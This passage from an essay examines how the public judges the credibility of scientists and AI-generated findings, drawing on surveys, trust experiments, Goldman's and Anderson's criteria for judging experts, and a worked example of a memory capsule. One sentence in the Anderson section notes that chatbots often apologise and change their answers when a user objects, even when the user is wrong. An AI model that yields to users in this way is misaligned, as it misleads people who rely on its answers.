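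Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the 1,235 participants found Wilson as credible when he posted about policy options or urged people to act as when he did neither. They trusted him less only when he posted a call for new nuclear power stations. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* adds that the other five posts did not damage his colleagues' credibility either.

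This evidence concerns one post by one fictional man, who worked for a university, not an energy company. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary but said they were not "a green light" for scientists to say anything without thinking of the consequences.

Later work suggests that the topic and the perceived motive matter. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who also supported a controversial or an uncontroversial solution, on subjects such as flu and marijuana. Advocacy raised credibility in some cases and lowered it in one, depending partly on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Open partisanship seems to be riskier. About 3,700 Americans rated invented academics whose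 posts varied in political slant. They found the neutral academics most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more strongly partisan in either direction.

All these experiments measure a source's credibility, meaning how far people believe it, rather than its reliability. Participants could not have responded to Wilson's reliability, because he had no record and the researchers varied only what he posted. A scientist who advocates may still be careful with evidence, and a neutral tone is easy to imitate.

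Readers can also be too suspicious. Oostrom cites evidence that doctors discount trials funded by drug companies. Some discount is justified, but if doctors discount every sponsored trial equally, a company gains nothing by registering its trials and publishing its failures.

An AI company that only wanted to be believed could therefore use this research to decide what to leave out. If the maker of the customer service assistant deleted its sentence about regulation, some readers would probably trust the announcement more. But the 12% figure would be no more reliable, because managers would still have chosen who used the assistant.

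## How do people without expertise judge AI-generated science, and how should they?

Learning that a scientist used AI can change how much people believe her, just as learning her politics can. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a preregistered, representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK. 77% supported public funding for scientific research in general, but 42% supported it for research involving generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust both the science and the scientists less if the scientists had used generative AI.

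Support fell most among people who knew more about science, and among younger, female and politically liberal people, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop. Ipsos' *The application of science*, based on a 2025 survey of UK attitudes, found that people felt relatively well informed about AI but were divided over it. Among those who felt at least slightly informed, 33% thought its benefits outweighed its risks and 36% thought the reverse.

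### What the surveys asked

Other surveys that seem to show more favorable attitudes used different questions. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 whether they supported "research that involves artificial intelligence". About 61% agreed at least somewhat, and 46.5% supported federal funding for it. But that phrase could mean research that builds AI as well as research that uses it, and respondents had read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars and military programs. The survey also had no matching question about research without AI, so unlike the UK survey, it can't show whether AI lowered support.

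Americans with a university degree were more likely to support the federal funding (54.5%) than those who had not gone beyond high school (35.2%). This can be consistent with the UK result because the UK researchers measured a fall in support. For example, if support fell from 90% to 50% among people who know a lot about science, and from 65% to 38% among everyone else, the first group would show the larger fall but still be more supportive.

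Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, asked Americans to rate scientists on a five-point scale. In February 2025, scientists who work on AI scored 3.65 for competence, compared with 3.91 for scientists in general. The gap was much larger for trustworthiness, 2.97 compared with 3.56. AI scientists scored lowest on whether their work avoids unintended consequences. The questions were about people who study AI, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the public would believe a discovery made with AI in another field. But they suggest that people can think a group is competent without trusting it, a distinction O'Neill wants them to make.

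These ratings had not improved since 2024, even though people had more experience of AI. They also differed less by politics than ratings of science in general did. Liberals' overall ratings of science were 0.85 points higher than conservatives', while the difference for AI was 0.28.

Company ownership seems to lower trust too. In a King's College London survey of 4,262 UK adults, reported in Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 63% rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher, but only 34% rated scientists at private companies that highly. The researchers concluded that trust depended less on judgements of expertise than on whether people felt scientists were on the side of people like them.

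Many people want a human involved when AI is used in medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of American adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. According to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, 81% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll would want a human doctor involved even if an AI system had proved more reliable.

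A patient may reasonably want somebody who can take responsibility for a mistake, even though that answer seems to ignore reliability. Many people may not realize that the program can't do this. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 65% agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions.

### Using AI without trusting it

People who say in surveys that they distrust AI often use it anyway. taz's *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2026* reports that 28% of Germans ask AI medical questions, but only 6% trust the information it gives, compared with 41% for medical staff. The main attractions were that AI is always available and easy to understand. Only 45% said they understood what medical staff told them. In an interview with Resch-Esser (2026), *KI scheint vor allem die Rolle der Übersetzerin zu spielen*, the survey's makers suggested that AI mainly acts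 as a translator.

The American figures are similar. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 51% of people in the Quinnipiac poll used AI for research, while 21% trusted its information most of the time or almost always. The two figures are consistent if people use AI to find leads and then check them.

Some people evidently don't check what AI tells them. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites two studies by Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, in which people who understood AI less were markedly more likely to change their decisions to match its output, often against the views of experts. The public may therefore be too suspicious of AI when polled about it, yet trust a chatbot's answers too much. Neither attitude depends much on whether a particular answer is reliable.

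### One text, two sources

Experiments can separate the effect of a source from the quality of its information. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 1,059 people in Germany the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They told some participants that it came from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", and others that it came from a chatbot called ChatAI.

Participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also found the information more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 versus 4.96). They thought the scientist was more objective, and this accounted for most of the difference in trust. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would score higher on trustworthiness and credibility, because people often think of machines as free from human bias.

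The researchers also showed the text to some participants all at once and to others bit by bit, with signs that somebody was typing. The gradual version made both sources seem more objective. Signs of typing aren't evidence that a claim about sunscreen is true, so this extra confidence was cultivated trust.

A warning had much less effect in an earlier experiment with 508 people. Greussing and colleagues told half of them that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. This made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answer. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received such information, but excluding those participants didn't change the result.

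These experiments ran in 2023 and early 2024, and participants read a finished chat instead of asking their own questions. The differences were also modest, and participants did not reject the chatbot, which still scored 5.11 out of 7.

### The price of honesty

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on how disclosing the use of AI affects trust, covering tasks such as grading students' work and managing investments. Participants trusted people who disclosed their use of AI less than those who said nothing. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect, and even participants with favourable views of technology showed it to some degree. However, participants trusted people even less when someone else exposed their use of AI.

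Scientific papers may differ from investment funds, but the UK survey suggests that scientists would face a similar loss of trust if people learned they had used AI. *From political speeches to songs* (Kennedy, 2025) also found that Americans' reactions to learning that AI was involved leaned negative in all seven situations surveyed, though many people had no strong reaction.

Some loss of trust may be reasonable. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that if AI agents draft and analyse more papers, the public may fairly ask whether the named authors understand their own claims. But authors who disclose their use of AI lose trust that authors who hide it keep.

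Suppose that 60 out of 100 papers used AI but only 20 disclose it. The 80 papers without a disclosure then include 40 that used AI. If 20% of papers that used AI are wrong and 10% of the rest are, then 20% of the papers with a disclosure are wrong, compared with 15% of those without one. A reader who assumes that papers without a disclosure didn't use AI will think the gap is 10 percentage points when it is 5. And if authors who disclose their use of AI also check it more carefully, so that only 12% of their papers are wrong, she will put more trust in the papers without a disclosure even though they are wrong more often.

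Readers then trust authors who honestly disclose AI use less than those who successfully hide it, which gives authors a reason to hide it. If admitting to AI use lowers trust in an author by 10 points on some scale and being exposed lowers it by 25, an author who stays silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Journals could change this by asking every author the same specific questions about AI and checking some of the answers. Readers would learn how common AI use is, and an author who answered honestly would no longer stand out.

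Readers may also compare AI-assisted work with an ideal that human science has never met. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* found that the public tended to see science almost as a machine for producing truths, while scientists were more likely to mention its biases and limits. The samples were small, and the study did not test whether this view makes people suspicious of AI.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

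Polls and experiments describe how people do judge. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman, whose theory of reliability Durán and Formanek adapted, asked how they should. He imagined a novice who has to choose between two experts but can't assess their evidence directly. She can use five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
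- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including academic degrees
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

**Arguments.** Goldman thought a novice might learn something from seeing which of two experts could answer the other's objections, even if she couldn't follow the details. He also worried that a quick, smooth reply might reflect only skill at debating. AI makes this worry much greater, because a chatbot can answer any objection within seconds, whether or not the objection is sound, and its explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. A novice has better evidence when a specialist who had criticized a result says publicly that the reply satisfied her.

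Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would agree with whatever he said. Agreement among AI models can be worth just as little, even though they aren't followers in quite this way. If four chatbots all base their answers about a new drug on the company's press release, a reader who asks all four has still consulted only one source.

People without expertise can use other experts' appraisals to judge AI-generated science. An AI program has no doctorate for them to check, and a famous company's name is a poor substitute. A high benchmark score is more informative, but only about the kind of problem the benchmark tests. Assessments of the finding itself, such as those from a drug regulator or Cochrane, are better still. Publication in a journal is also some evidence that a finding is sound, but weaker evidence than many readers suppose, since reviewers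 have missed thousands of invented references.

**Interests and biases.** This kind of evidence remains the most usable for AI-generated science, because a reader needs no chemistry to find out who sells the drug. She should ask about the people who chose the question and published the answer, even if the program has nothing to gain. One participant in research by CaSE (2026), which campaigns for science in the UK, reasoned roughly as Goldman's novice should, saying that scientists have a "producer interest" in funding but "also have the knowledge".

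**Track records.** Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. A novice may not be able to follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Public tests such as CASP and First Proof do something similar for AI. But many other records are private, and a list of successes doesn't show how reliable a system is if outsiders can't see its failures.

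### Anderson's three criteria

Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) offers a more practical test. She tells laypeople to judge scientists on their expertise, honesty and responsiveness to evidence, then check whether those who pass agree. She applied her criteria to global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and web access could use them easily.

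Anderson ranks people by expertise, from those with no training to leading researchers in the field. A reader can apply this ranking to the people who checked an AI-generated result. A computer scientist who built an AI system for biology may know little biology, so his approval of its findings should count for less than a biologist's.

Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past deception and misleading quotation, and they apply to companies much as they do to people. For example, if a company advertised the score of an expensive system but sold a cheaper one, readers would have good reason to doubt its next announcement.

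Readers need to take the most care when judging responsiveness to evidence. Anderson distrusts people who avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. A public correction is a better sign of responsiveness than a chatbot's apology. A chatbot can seem responsive by Anderson's standard because it often apologizes and changes its answer when a user objects, but it may do so even when the user is wrong, and the company's published claim stays the same. The physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof published its known problems and changed their own policy after criticism, which gives readers a reason to take their next report seriously.

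Most AI-generated science is harder for non-experts to judge than global warming, because no large body of independent experts has studied the question for decades. Experts may not have reached a consensus on a finding announced last week.

### Six questions for a reader

The parts of Goldman's and Anderson's tests that still apply to AI-generated science form a short list of questions. Their order matters because an early answer may make the later questions unnecessary.

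1. What would I do differently if I believed this, and what would a mistake cost?
2. What did the researchers measure, and in whom?
3. Who gains if I believe it?
4. Has anyone who doesn't depend on those people tested it again, preferably with new data?
5. How many other things did they try, and can outsiders see what failed?
6. Who will correct the claim if it is wrong, and have they corrected one before?

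If nothing depends on the answer to the first question, a reader can stop there and leave the matter open. A clear yes to the fourth question from a competent group is worth more than good answers to the last two. If the answer to the fourth is no, the reader needs the last two to decide whether the claim is even a promising lead.

The list leaves out how advanced the AI system is and how well it explains the result. These may impress a reader, but they would stay the same if the company became careless.

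### "AI finds capsule that slows memory loss by 40%"

Suppose a reader in her sixties sees this headline. She may well ask a chatbot about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice and the same share use them for diet and fitness information. The chatbot gives her a clear account of how the capsule's main ingredient protects brain cells. She sets the account aside and looks for answers to her questions.

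*What did they measure?* The company's AI system picked the ingredient by searching health records, then analysed a six-month trial of 120 people over 60. Half took the capsule and half took a placebo. By the end, the number of words people could remember from a 15-word list had fallen by an average of 1.0 in the placebo group and 0.6 in the capsule group, so the 40% figure represents a difference of 0.4 words.

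*Who gains?* The company sells the capsule for $30 a month.

*Has anyone else tested it?* Nobody has.

*What else did they try?* The trial's public registration lists eight memory tests, but the announcement mentions only one. Suppose the capsule does nothing and each test had a 5% chance of favouring it by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would favour it was 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). Memory tests overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower, but still well above 5%. The company also doesn't reveal how many ingredients its system considered.

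*Who will correct it?* The announcement names no scientist, and no regulator has checked the claim, because a company in the United States can sell a supplement without first proving to the FDA that it works.

The reader estimates perhaps a 10% chance that the capsule works as advertised. Another careful person might say 5% or 20%, but the reader has good reason to think the headline is much too confident, and she reached that view without knowing any brain science.

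### The same evidence at different stakes

Whether 10% is enough depends on what she plans to do, as Rudner argued about scientists. The stakes change how sure she needs to be before acting, but not how likely the capsule is to work.

If she only wants to mention it to a friend, she can truthfully say that a company claims to have found something and that nobody has confirmed it.

If she is healthy, a low probability that the capsule works may be enough to justify buying it. Suppose a real effect would be worth $300 a month to her. A 10% chance of that effect is worth $30, which is what the capsule costs, so trying it would not be foolish if it were safe. She might still prefer to wait for a better study.

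If she takes medicine to prevent blood clots, safety matters more than the $30. Only 60 people in the trial took the capsule. If it caused dangerous bleeding in one user in 200, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 60 had experienced it. She should ask a pharmacist before taking it, no matter how strong the evidence is that it helps memory.

If she has noticed serious memory problems, she shouldn't try the capsule instead of seeing a doctor, even if she thinks it has a 50% chance of working. Some causes of memory loss, such as a lack of vitamin B12, are treatable, and delay could do lasting harm.

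Giving the capsule to a million people would cost a health service $360 million a year at the retail price. The service should pay for a large independent trial first, because even an expensive trial would cost much less than a year's supply of a useless capsule.

Suppose that a university uses public money to test the capsule on 800 people. It names the word list in advance as its main test and finds the same difference. The reader should become much more confident that the effect is real. She might then buy the capsule, but the health service might still refuse, because remembering four-tenths of a word more may not be worth $360 million.

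### Should this be the reader's job?

Few people who see ten health headlines a week have time to look up the trial registration behind each one. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2022) that most people already respond sensibly to the signals around them, but that others have polluted those signals, for example by setting up journals that will publish anything for a fee. He doubts that tests like Goldman's and Anderson's can protect laypeople, because those who want to mislead them can fake the signs of expertise. He would rather clean up the information environment than train each person to cope with it.

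AI strengthens his case by making such fakes easier to produce. Anderson's own results also partly support him. She thought her criteria were easy to apply, yet many Americans still disagreed with climate scientists, and she saw reforming political discussion as part of the remedy.

Much of the public seems to want institutions to do more. NatCen, a British research organization, found that 72% of adults supported laws to regulate AI, and 58% favoured an independent regulator. Many said they would be more comfortable if they could appeal an AI system's decision to a human.

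But institutions can fail too, as Gujarat's certified pollution auditors did, so somebody has to judge them. People already do, though often on evidence that has little to do with a particular finding. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Umfrage in über 100 Ländern* reports that a survey in more than 100 countries by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, found especially high trust in science where people had experienced good healthcare. Good hospitals are some evidence that a country's medical institutions are competent. But a woman who judges by her local hospital could easily trust the capsule too much if the hospital is excellent, and might refuse a sound vaccine if it is terrible.

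Judging institutions is still much less work than judging findings. A reader with good reason to trust one drug regulator can rely on its decisions about thousands of drugs. She can ask most of the same questions about the regulator, such as who funds it and whether it publishes its mistakes. She doesn't have to look into this herself if journalists, scientists and patient groups do and she hears what they find.

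It matters who tells her. In CaSE's research, 84% of people said they would trust information about research from research charities, but only 38% said the same of journalists. People who would ignore a warning about the capsule in a newspaper might therefore listen to the same warning from a charity. But public trust in the charity doesn't make it right, and a company might fund it partly to benefit from its reputation.

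Institutions should take on most of the work of checking AI-generated findings. Regulators or journals could require anyone announcing such a finding to state who paid for the work, how many things the system tried and whether anyone independent has repeated the result. A reader could then find this information in a minute instead of spending an evening on it. She would still have to decide which institutions to trust, and only she can judge how much a mistake would harm her.
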